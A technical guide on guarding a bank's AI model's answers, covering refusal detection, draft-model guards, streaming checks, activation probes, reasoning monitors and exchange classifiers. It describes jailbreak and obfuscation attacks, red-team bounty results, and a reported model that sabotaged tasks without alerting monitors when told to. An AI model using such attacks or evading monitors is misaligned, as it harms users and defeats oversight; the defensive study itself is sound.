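A single flag is weak evidence against a customer. With a false positive rate of 1%, a customer who sends 20 harmless messages has an 18% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. This assumes that the errors are independent, and they often aren't. A customer who keeps asking about fraud on his account may trigger the same false alarm every time, so an employee should read the messages before the bank closes an account.

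### Recognizing refusals and harmful answers

To separate refused attacks from successful ones, the software has to recognize refusals. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes refusals the model writes from those where the system blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. A response check has no text to read when the system blocks a request, so the bank would have to log blocked requests separately.

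*UniSAFE* finds written refusals by searching the first 20 characters of the output for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". That worked for the benchmark, according to a manual inspection, but it would work badly in customer service, where "Sorry about the double charge, I've refunded one payment" would count as a refusal.

Checks that label responses as refusals or compliance need a rule for responses that mix the two. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares how often models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali, labels each response as refused, complied or unclear. It counts a response as complied if it opens with a safety disclaimer and then gives substantive instructions. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) uses a separate label, partial refusal, for any response that combines refusal and compliance. The same model could therefore have different refusal rates under the two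 schemes.

A guard model can also refuse to judge a response. *SomaliBench Eval* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its judge, and the judge's safety layer declined 34 of the 800 pairs. A native speaker labeled those 34 by hand and found compliance in only three. If the bank's software had treated a refusal by the guard as proof of a harmful answer, it would have been wrong in most of these cases.

Harmful content can be harder to detect in responses than in requests. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 label their prompts and responses in all four categories and compared its labels with the human labels.

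| Text graded by GPT-5 | Harmful labels found | False positive rate | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 92% | 4% | 82% |
| Responses | 48% | 5% | 23% |

The false positive rates, calculated here from the published precision and recall, are nearly the same. The share of flags that were correct fell so far partly because harmful responses were much rarer than harmful prompts. That rarity can't explain the drop from 92% to 48%, which was measured only on the harmful texts.

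A review of the errors found that 47% involved educational or explanatory answers and 43% involved words that triggered a flag regardless of context. Adding a few examples from the data to GPT-5's instructions made little difference.

Llama Guard's high score for responses is consistent with this, because Meta had trained it on the same kind of data, and more than half of the responses in its dataset were harmful. The bank should expect results closer to GPT-5's until it tests a guard on its own assistant's answers.

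### What waiting for the answer costs

A response check can't save the cost of the model call, because the model has already run. If AWS's service blocks a request, the customer pays only for the check. If it blocks a response, the customer pays for the model call and for checking both the request and the response, according to *Guardrail Cost Dashboards*, a guide to these charges by the software vendor Karini AI.

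As with parallel request checks, the wasted model calls add little expense if few responses are flagged. Checking responses may cost more than checking requests because responses are longer. In the Microsoft data, the median prompt had 21 tokens and the median response had 221.

The delay matters more. If the first token takes 0.6 seconds and the check takes 0.35 seconds, as in the earlier example, a model that then writes 60 tokens a second finishes a 221-token response after 4.3 seconds. The check brings the total to about 4.6 seconds, so a customer who could have started reading after 0.6 seconds waits four seconds longer to see any text.

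If the bank delivers the text before checking it, the check can't prevent the harm. The application can delete a leaked address from the screen, but the customer may have already read it or taken a screenshot. A custom LiteLLM check that runs after a streamed answer can likewise only record a problem.

### Judging draft answers from a small model

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tried to get the benefit of reading an answer without waiting for the main model to write one. Their design works in three steps:

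1. A very small language model, the draft model, writes 20 answers to the request.
2. A guard model judges each draft together with the request.
3. If the guard flags more than 15% of the drafts, which means at least four of the 20, the software refuses the request. Otherwise it sends the request to the main model and delivers the answer without another check.

A jailbreak written for a large model often works on a small one too, and the design relies on this. In the paper's tests, harmless prompts almost never led to an unsafe draft, so even a modest share of unsafe drafts was a warning sign. This share is in effect an estimate of r(x), the probability that a request leads to a harmful answer, but for the draft model instead of the main one.

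Cai and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones. All three used the same guard, Llama Guard 2, but gave it different text to check: the request alone, the request with the drafts, or the request with the main model's finished response. The draft models were OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, which have roughly 1/500 as many parameters as the largest main model.

The attacks covered 50 harmful goals, such as fraud and hacking. The published averages are for two automated methods of writing jailbreaks. GCG uses the target model's gradients to search for effective text, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm. The target models were Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3 medium. The guard and all three targets date from 2024, so the error rates may not hold for current models.

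| What the guard reads | Time to reject an attack | Accuracy on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.3–0.4 s | 98% |
| Request and drafts | 0.4–1.4 s | 98% |
| Request and finished response | From up to 8.8 s (Phi-3) to over 334 s (Qwen1.5) | 98–99% |

Llama Guard 2 detected 71.6% of the AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3 when it read only the request. Adding drafts from OPT-125M lowered the failure rate by an average of 32.4% across GCG and AutoDAN attacks. The standard deviation was 32.9% because the benefit depended heavily on the attack. The average reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN.

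The OPT drafts reduced the failure rate by an average of 17.4% compared with checking the finished response, with a standard deviation of 44.7%. This large spread suggests that the drafts did worse than the response check in some settings. Cai and colleagues claim a consistent advantage only for Llama 3. SmolLM-135M gave slightly smaller average reductions, 29.0% compared with the request check and 13.9% compared with the response check.

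The speed advantage is real, but the longest times depend as much on the equipment as on response checks. The experiments ran on a single data-center GPU, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens. If an answer took 334 seconds to reach that limit, the model generated about three tokens a second. A commercial provider would usually be much faster, so the bank would save seconds per blocked attack instead of minutes.

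The guard's 98% accuracy on harmless prompts means it flagged 2% of them, which would be about 200 false alarms a day at 10,000 messages a day. The prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and general knowledge tasks, so the result doesn't show how often a tiny model would write something alarming in reply to a legitimate question about card fraud.

### How refused attacks affect the comparison

Cai and colleagues count a failure for every attack prompt that a guard passes, and they don't mention removing prompts that the target model refused. So if the model refuses an attack and the response check correctly passes the refusal, they count a failure for the check even though nobody received anything harmful.

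Let q be the share of attacks that the model answers harmlessly, m the check's miss rate on harmful answers, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. Its measured failure rate is then:

```
failure rate = (1 - q) * m + q * (1 - f)
```

Suppose the model refuses 400 of 1,000 attacks, and a perfect response check flags the 600 harmful answers and passes the 400 refusals. Then q = 0.4 and m and f are both 0, so the check's failure rate is 40%. A draft design that flags 800 of the 1,000 prompts has a failure rate of only 20%, even if all 200 attacks it passes lead to harmful answers.

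The published results don't show how large q was. It could have been large, because the researchers turned off early stopping and collected prompts from every round of each automated search. Early rounds may include attacks that didn't yet work. If the comparison used those prompts, a good response check would have passed many of the resulting refusals.

The draft design also counts a refusal by the draft model as a sign of a harmful prompt, which helps it detect attacks, whereas a refusal by the target model can only hurt the response check's score.

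None of this affects the comparison between checking drafts and checking the request alone, since both try to detect attempts. The comparison with the response check supports using drafts to find attackers, but it doesn't show that drafts would keep more harmful answers from users. To test that, researchers would need to count the harmful answers each design delivers.

Cai and colleagues also describe how an attacker might adapt by searching for a prompt that makes the main model comply while the draft model stays harmless. They argue that this would be difficult because the models divide text into different tokens, but they don't report testing it.

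The bank couldn't replace the address check with 20 drafts from a much smaller model, because whether the main model copies the right address from two retrieved records depends on that model and that particular answer.

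## Checking a response while it is being generated

Checking a complete answer before delivery keeps the user waiting, and checking it after delivery comes too late to prevent harm. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents a guard model for streamed answers, uses the term "exposure window" for the time before the verdict, when the user may already be reading unsafe text. By default, OpenAI's library of ready-made checks holds the text until the checks finish. In streaming mode, the checks run while the user reads, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content "may briefly appear" before a check triggers.

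### Holding, releasing or checking in pieces

The bank can hold the whole answer until a check passes it. Or it can deliver the text immediately and check the finished answer afterwards, so that it can at least warn a person whose address leaked. A streaming check is a compromise between the two, reading the answer piece by piece as the model generates it.

LiteLLM's default handling of streamed answers differs between custom and built-in checks. A custom check in `post_call` mode can only record a problem in a streamed answer. For built-in checks that use `apply_guardrail`, such as the one for Bedrock Guardrails, LiteLLM collects the whole answer and releases it only if it passes. A bank that replaces a built-in check with its own code in the same mode can therefore no longer block streamed answers. Developers can make a built-in check record-only by setting `streaming_buffer_until_moderated`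 to false and `streaming_end_of_stream_only` to true.

Custom code can block streamed text if it uses LiteLLM's streaming iterator hook. LiteLLM's sample code for that hook passes every piece of text on unchanged, so the developer has to write the checking and any buffering.

Other products check the response in pieces. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a toolkit that collects 200 tokens by default, checks them, and carries the last 50 over into the next check so that it can read a sentence that spans two pieces. A proxy by Cisco scans the first buffered text before releasing it, scans again each time the text grows by at least 500 characters, and checks the complete answer at the end. Bedrock Guardrails scans each piece before release by default. It also has an asynchronous mode that releases text immediately and blocks only what comes after a violation, but this mode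 can't mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

The size of the pieces largely determines how long the customer waits. Suppose an answer takes 8 seconds, with 0.6 seconds until the first token and then 444 tokens at 60 per second. Each check takes 0.35 seconds, regardless of the length of the text.

| Arrangement | First visible text | Unchecked text the customer may read |
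|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 8.35 s | None |
| Release everything, check afterwards | 0.6 s | All 444 tokens |
| Check 200 tokens, then show them | 4.3 s | None |
| Show 200 tokens, then check them | 3.9 s | Up to 200 tokens |
| Check 50 tokens, then show them | 1.8 s | None |
| Check a 20-token sentence, then show it | 1.3 s | None |

The fourth row is NVIDIA's default. In NVIDIA's documented steps, the buffer fills before the customer receives anything, so showing the text before the check saves only the 0.35 seconds that the check takes. The bank would do better to set `stream_first` to false and use smaller pieces, which would protect the customer and show text sooner.

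Smaller pieces need more checks. The 444-token answer needs three checks if it is split into pieces of 200 tokens, nine with pieces of 50 and 23 with pieces of 20. If the checks run one after another and each takes longer than the model needs to write the next piece, the checks fall behind the model. With 50-token pieces and a check that takes a full second, the customer would receive the end of the answer after 10.4 seconds, later than if the bank had held the whole answer and checked it once.

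### Withholding the last few characters

Small pieces can also hide what a check is looking for. Suppose a retrieved record contains a card number in a format that the bank's request mask skipped, and the model repeats the number in its answer. The provider sends the answer in two chunks:

```
chunk 1: "The payment on card 4929 1234"
chunk 2: " 5678 9012 appears twice."
```

Each chunk contains only eight digits of the number, so a 16-digit pattern matches neither. If the software releases the first chunk right away, half of the number is already on the screen when the rest arrives.

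The solution is to withhold the end of the text until enough of the following text has arrived. The longest number that the bank's pattern matches has 19 characters, including spaces, so the code keeps back 19:

```
def mask_stream(chunks, hold=19):
    raw, masked, sent = "", "", 0
    for chunk in chunks:
        raw += chunk
        masked = CARD.sub(r"**** **** **** \1", raw)
        ready = max(sent, len(masked) - hold)
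        yield masked[sent:ready]
        sent = ready
    yield masked[sent:]
```

After the first chunk, the customer receives "The paymen" and the software keeps "t on card 4929 1234". When the second chunk arrives, the pattern matches the complete number and the software masks it. The software then releases "t on card \*\*\*\* \*\*\*\* \*\*\*\* " and, once the answer is complete, "9012 appears twice." LiteLLM offers the same protection through `stream_holdback_chars`, a value that a check can set while an answer streams.

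The delay is tiny. Nineteen characters are about five tokens, which the model writes in less than a tenth of a second.

The code searches the raw text again each time instead of adding new text to an already masked version. Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026), a design record for an open-source project that withholds 128 bytes, explains that if the software masks the first part of a secret key too early, the asterisks break the pattern and the rest of the key goes out unmasked. Netresearch's first design also stopped masking after 50 kilobytes, which leaked any later keys. The company removed that limit the next day.

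Withholding text works for patterns with a known maximum length. Most addresses would fit within about a hundred characters, but a false promise about the refund policy might depend on two sentences at opposite ends of the answer. Masking is also the only remedy Netresearch applies to a live stream, so a check that must be able to reject the whole answer needs to run without streaming.

### Judging an unfinished answer

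A guard model that reads an unfinished answer may misjudge it because the meaning depends on what comes next. Suppose a customer asks how to recognize a scam, and the assistant's answer begins with "Move your savings to this safe account immediately". If the next words are "is what a fraudster will tell you", the answer is good advice, but a guard that judges only the opening words could reasonably stop it as an attempt to steal the customer's money.

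*FreoStream* (2026) argues that this missing text often leads streaming guards to block sensitive but harmless content and makes them less reliable against jailbreaks. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging every token makes the problem worse, because the guard has to judge fragments and its verdicts become unstable. It instead checks each complete sentence while the model writes the next one. The guard would still block the scam answer if the assistant put the warning in a second sentence, but it wouldn't have to judge half a clause.

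Developers train many guard models on complete answers and then apply them to partial ones. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found that such guards stop harmful answers relatively late, because they are more accurate when they have more of the text. The paper introduced a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label for each token, so that guards can learn from partial text. Labels this detailed are expensive to produce, and *Predict, Don't React* avoids them by training its guard to predict whether an answer will become harmful, rather than to find the exact point where it did.

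### Predicting the whole answer from its beginning

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic system that used forecasting. Two classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One read the request, and the other read only the answer. After each token of the answer, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful.

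To train the second classifier, the researchers gave each complete answer a label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier had to predict that label from the first token, then from the first two, and so on to the end. With p_t as its prediction after t tokens, the loss for an answer of T tokens is:

```
loss = λ * L_next + sum over t = 1..T of BCE(y, p_t)

BCE(y, p) = -ln(p)        if y = 1
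BCE(y, p) = -ln(1 - p)    if y = 0
```

L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Sharma and colleagues included it to stabilize training, and λ sets its weight. The second term penalizes every prediction that differs from the final label, so recognizing a harmful answer early lowers the classifier's loss.

The software stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold. It can't resume later, even if the following scores are low, and the loss should reflect this. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier partly on the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. Suppose the classifier gives these scores to the first four tokens of a harmless answer:

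| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the customer would not receive the third token or anything after it. If the loss uses the individual scores, the four tokens add 1.58 to it, which reflects the classifier's lower score at the fourth token. If it uses the cumulative maximum, they add 2.56, because the false alarm at the third token counts again at every later position.

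The cumulative maximum has a drawback. Only the token with the highest score affects the training update, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with the individual scores s_t and gradually switched to the maximum:

```
p_t = (1 - ω) * s_t + ω * max(s_1, ..., s_t)
```

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

The streaming classifier can store its intermediate results, so it only has to process the new token each time. It processes 444 tokens to check the 444-token answer, whereas a guard without this storage that rereads the answer so far after every 50 tokens, and once more at the end, would process 2,244.

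### Text released after the flag

A correct verdict helps only if the software stops the text in time. Anthropic tested an early version of its system with 405 invited people, who tried to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000.

One report seemed to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the harmful content. A mistake in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, or about two seconds of text at 60 tokens a second. A postal address takes perhaps 15 tokens, so a similar mistake at the bank could release several addresses.

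NVIDIA's default setting can release even more unchecked text by design, since the customer receives each 200-token piece before the check runs. A bank that has chosen to check first should test the whole path to the customer's screen, not just the classifier. It could install a fake guard that flags every answer at the 50th token and count how many tokens appear on the screen.

Stopping a response midway also leaves the application with an incomplete answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stream then ends with the stop reason `refusal`, the same one a declined request receives. In 2025, Anthropic told developers to supply their own message to the user and to remove or update the refused turn before continuing the conversation.

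The bank should usually remove the fragment from the screen as well. "You don't need to report the card stolen" is dangerous advice if the software cuts off "unless you have lost it".

### Reading the model's internal states

The checks described so far use only text, so they could run at the bank's gateway. An activation probe is a small classifier that instead reads the model's internal states, so the bank could use one only on a model it runs itself. These states, called activations, are long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token, and they represent what the model has processed so far. *Kelp* (2025) presents a probe that developers can attach to an existing model without retraining it.

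The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained one on Claude Sonnet 4 with activations from all layers:

```
z_t = w · a_t + b
p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z_t))
```

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, and w and b are the learned weights and offset. A positive z_t means that the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Running a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

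A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers averaged the score, z, over the last 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the estimated probability of harm is 20%. Without averaging, that one token would have raised the estimate above 99.9% and stopped the answer. After training, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing one number instead of 16.

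Averaging also delays justified flags. If an answer turns harmful and its token scores change from −2 to 2, the 16-token average rises above zero only at the ninth harmful token. The operator could allow for this delay by withholding the last ten or so tokens, just as the bank withholds the end of a possible card number.

#### Why a harmless beginning needs special treatment

The training labels in this work describe a whole exchange, not each token, which causes a problem when a harmful answer starts harmlessly. Two answers might both begin by explaining that criminals copy cards with a device called a skimmer, but then one explains how to spot a skimmer on a cash machine and the other explains how to build one. The shared beginning appears in training once with label 0 and once with label 1, so the best score for it under an ordinary loss is 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

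For a classifier that forecasts the whole answer, as in the 2025 system, 0.5 is a sensible estimate. But a probe that has to stop text only when harm appears should score the beginning close to 0. Cunningham and colleagues achieved this by giving each token a weight that depends on its own averaged score, m_t:

```
v_t  = exp(m_t / τ) / (sum over s of exp(m_s / τ))
loss = sum over t of v_t * BCE(y, σ(m_t))
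```

A small τ concentrates the loss on the tokens with the highest scores, and a large τ spreads it evenly. The researchers used τ = 1.

Suppose a harmful answer has 100 harmless tokens that score −4, followed by 20 harmful ones that score 4, as the operator wants. An unweighted average would give a loss of 3.35, almost all of it from the harmless tokens, and training would push their scores up. With the weights, those 100 tokens together get less than 0.2% of the total weight, and the loss falls to about 0.02. In an answer that is harmless throughout, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalizes it heavily.

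Both changes reduced the number of attacks the probe let through on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. The probe with neither change let through the most, and the one with both let through the fewest. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The best probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic has since tested a probe as the first stage of a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

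The evaluation counts an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, even near the end of the answer, so it doesn't show how much harmful text users would have received. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting may underestimate how often attacks succeed. For the bank, a flag that comes after the full address would be a failure.

### Google's probes for long requests

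Google has also deployed probes, but the published research covers only requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but didn't test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. Such a probe runs after the model has processed the request and before it generates any of the answer. Unlike a separate guard model, the probe doesn't have to process the request again.

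The main difficulty was prompt length. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can easily miss a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens score 6 and the other 999,980 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1.

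Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the passage, but a long prompt also contains many harmless tokens that could score high by chance. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that calculates a weighted average over every window of ten neighboring tokens and uses the highest average as its score. The weights are learned and emphasize the most informative tokens.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
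|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over the prompt | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe, highest scores | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe largely solves the length problem, but it still misses about a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns and more than two-fifths of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

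The paper claims that its best probes are more accurate than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The cost advantage is clear, but the main results only partly support the accuracy claim. On a combined error score that weights false alarms on everyday traffic most heavily, the selected probe scored 2.64%, better than the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%) but worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%). Using Flash for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. Google drew on these findings when it deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

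A bank that runs its own model could face the same problem with a long conversation or a large set of retrieved documents. It should therefore test a probe on inputs as long as those it expects to receive, even if the probe works well on short ones.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A check can read this text before any harm occurs. For example, if a bank's assistant writes in its reasoning that a customer was charged only once but that a refund would end the complaint faster, the software can stop the refund. The answer alone might include only a statement that the bank has corrected the error.

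The company that runs a model can read its full reasoning, but customers may receive only a summary or nothing at all, depending on the provider. Checking the reasoning also works only if the model writes down the relevant information. Researchers call this property monitorability. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which describes monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior.

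OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

Most of this evidence comes from such adversarial tests, so it shows what the model can do when instructed, but not how often it hides anything in normal use. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company still monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, but treats this as a backup to the model's training.

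Clean reasoning is weaker evidence of good behavior when a model is less monitorable. In an invented example, the assistant misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, and a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 80% of those cases. If the monitor finds nothing in a task, the chance that the assistant misbehaved is about 0.2%. If the monitor catches only 40% of cases, that chance rises to about 0.6%. A flagged trace is useful at either catch rate, because the bank can hold the refund while an employee reviews the case.

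Future model designs could leave less written reasoning to check. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, which can run the same layers several times before producing a token and so do more of their work without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning, though they weren't necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

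## Judging the request and the response together

A request check and a response check can each judge its own text correctly and still miss harm that shows only when the two texts are read together. For example, a user can give a word a private meaning in the request, and the model can then use that word in its answer. No record would help a checker detect this, whereas if a response leaks an address, a bank can at least look up whose it is.

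### A message that neither text contains

Suppose the staff of a bank branch are planning a surprise party for their manager. The branch's AI assistant can read the shared calendar and is allowed to tell the manager about meetings but not about the party. The manager asks it what is planned for Saturday and tells it to answer with a code word. In request A, "tulip" means a party and "rose" means a meeting. In request B, the meanings are reversed.

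| | Answer: "tulip" | Answer: "rose" |
|---|---|---|
| Request A | Reveals the party | Reports a meeting |
| Request B | Reports a meeting | Reveals the party |

If all four combinations are equally common, each text on its own gives no information about the harm:

```
P(harm | request A) = P(harm | request B) = 1/2
P(harm | "tulip")   = P(harm | "rose")    = 1/2

P(harm | request A, "tulip") = 1
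P(harm | request A, "rose")  = 0
```

A request check that estimates the risk perfectly gives 50% for both requests, and a perfect response check gives 50% for both answers. Any rule that combines the two scores therefore receives the same pair in all four cases, and it is wrong about two of them whether it blocks all four or allows all four. Averaging the scores doesn't help. Passing them to a more powerful model can help only if that model also receives the request and the response.

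A developer who knew this code in advance could get around the problem. The request check could flag only request A, the response check could flag only "tulip", and the software could block the answer whenever the two verdicts match. But these verdicts identify the text each check read instead of estimating harm, and they work only for this code. The manager could choose any other word, and a yes-or-no verdict can't identify which one. The usual rules fail even with these tailored verdicts. Blocking only when both checks flag misses request B with "rose". Blocking when either check flags still misses that case and also blocks both harmless ones.

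Customers have ordinary reasons to give a word a private meaning. Someone might ask the assistant to call his savings account "the Italy fund", and the bank would have to turn him down if it refused every request of this kind. A check that reads both the request and the response can allow his request and still stop the assistant from revealing the party.

### Two weaknesses of separate classifiers

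Cunningham and colleagues found similar problems when they tested Anthropic's earlier system, in which one classifier read the request and another read only the answer. They describe two groups of attacks. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request across a longer, innocent-looking text and has the model reassemble it, so the request classifier never receives it in one piece. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer.

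Some disguises make sense only to a reader who has seen the request, as in the party example. Many others don't depend on the request, as the researchers point out, so a better response classifier could catch those without it.

Attacks of this kind also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The large difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the request, so the test doesn't measure how much a private code would reduce accuracy.

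### How an exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier judges the response in the light of the request that produced it. The one that Cunningham and colleagues built first reads the request alone and can refuse it, as a request check would. While the model writes, the classifier then judges the growing answer together with the request, each time another batch of tokens arrives:

```
if classifier(request) > limit: refuse
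answer = ""
for batch in model(request):
    answer = answer + batch
    if classifier(request, answer) > limit: stop
    deliver(batch)
```

The researchers expected this to help against both groups of attacks. When a model starts to answer a scattered request, it often reassembles the pieces into something resembling a cipher, and they had already trained their request classifiers to block ciphers. A disguised answer is also easier to recognize next to the request that set up the disguise.

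Like the 2025 streaming classifier, the exchange classifier stores its intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reread the request with every batch. For a 2,000-token request and a 444-token answer checked every 50 tokens, it processes 2,444 tokens instead of about 22,200.

Cunningham and colleagues' standard request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it unchanged instead of training a new model.

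### Separate classifiers against one exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by paying people to attack them. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 during the project.

A language model graded each answer against a list of key points. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. They set the thresholds of both systems so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

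| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Who reads the request | A classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 | A classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Who reads the answer | A smaller model, without the request | The same classifier, with the request |
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
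| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4, found after 27 hours on average | 1, found after 100 hours |

Participants found high-risk vulnerabilities about 2.1 times as often per attempt in the separate classifiers as in the exchange classifier. Participants reported the discovery times themselves, and the 100-hour figure comes from a single attack. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation because a larger model processed the answers.

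### How strong the comparison is

The counts are too small to settle which design is more robust. Participants found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in 921,000 attempts, and 24.5% of those attempts were against the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally robust, about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities should have turned up there. The probability of finding two or fewer is:

```
P(X ≤ 2) = sum over k = 0..2 of C(15, k) * 0.245^k * 0.755^(15 - k)
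         = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163
         = 0.249
```

A gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favor would therefore appear by chance about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's true vulnerability rate is very wide, from about a twentieth of the other system's rate to about twice that rate. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the discoveries as independent, and one person may find several related attacks.

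The two systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on that of its classifiers. This is reasonable, but Opus 4 might be better than Sonnet 3.7 at following a complicated attack, or better at refusing it, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

The difference in classifier size is a bigger problem. The first system used a small model that read only the answer, while the second used a larger model that also read the request. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from the larger model rather than the added context. Testing the larger model on the answer alone would have separated the two effects.

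Some evidence from ordinary traffic also favors the exchange classifier. In the first week after deployment, it refused 0.038% of requests, compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers. A lower refusal rate could mean that a classifier is too lenient, but participants didn't find more vulnerabilities in this one. The two figures come from different weeks, though, and the traffic may have differed.

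### The same classifier with and without the answer

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of different classifier sizes by giving the same classifiers different amounts of text. They collected answers from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then labeled answers harmful if they complied with a malicious intent. Gemini and two human annotators all gave the same label to 90% of a sample of 1,050 prompt-answer pairs.

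The researchers trained five classifiers on the request and the response together. They tested each one on 6,998 pairs, both with and without the response. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and flagging at random would give about 0.036.

| Classifier | Request alone | Request and response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
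| WildGuard 7B | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

Every classifier did better when given the response as well as the request. Without the response, more than half of the exchanges they flagged were harmless. One reason is that models respond differently to the same prompt. Of the 509 prompts that got a harmful answer from at least one model, 159 got one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. A request check that doesn't account for which model will answer can't predict these differences.

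The gap is probably too large, because Mishra and colleagues trained the classifiers on both the request and the response, then tested them on the request alone. They acknowledge that a classifier trained only on requests might do better. They didn't test any classifier on the response alone, so their results show only how much the response adds to the request. The case for an exchange classifier over a response check depends on how much the request adds to the response, which they didn't measure.

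The results support judging the exchange while the model is still writing. Given only the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their scores on the full response. In a 444-token answer, however, 30% is about 133 tokens, and a leaked address could appear well before that point.

### Reducing the cost with two stages

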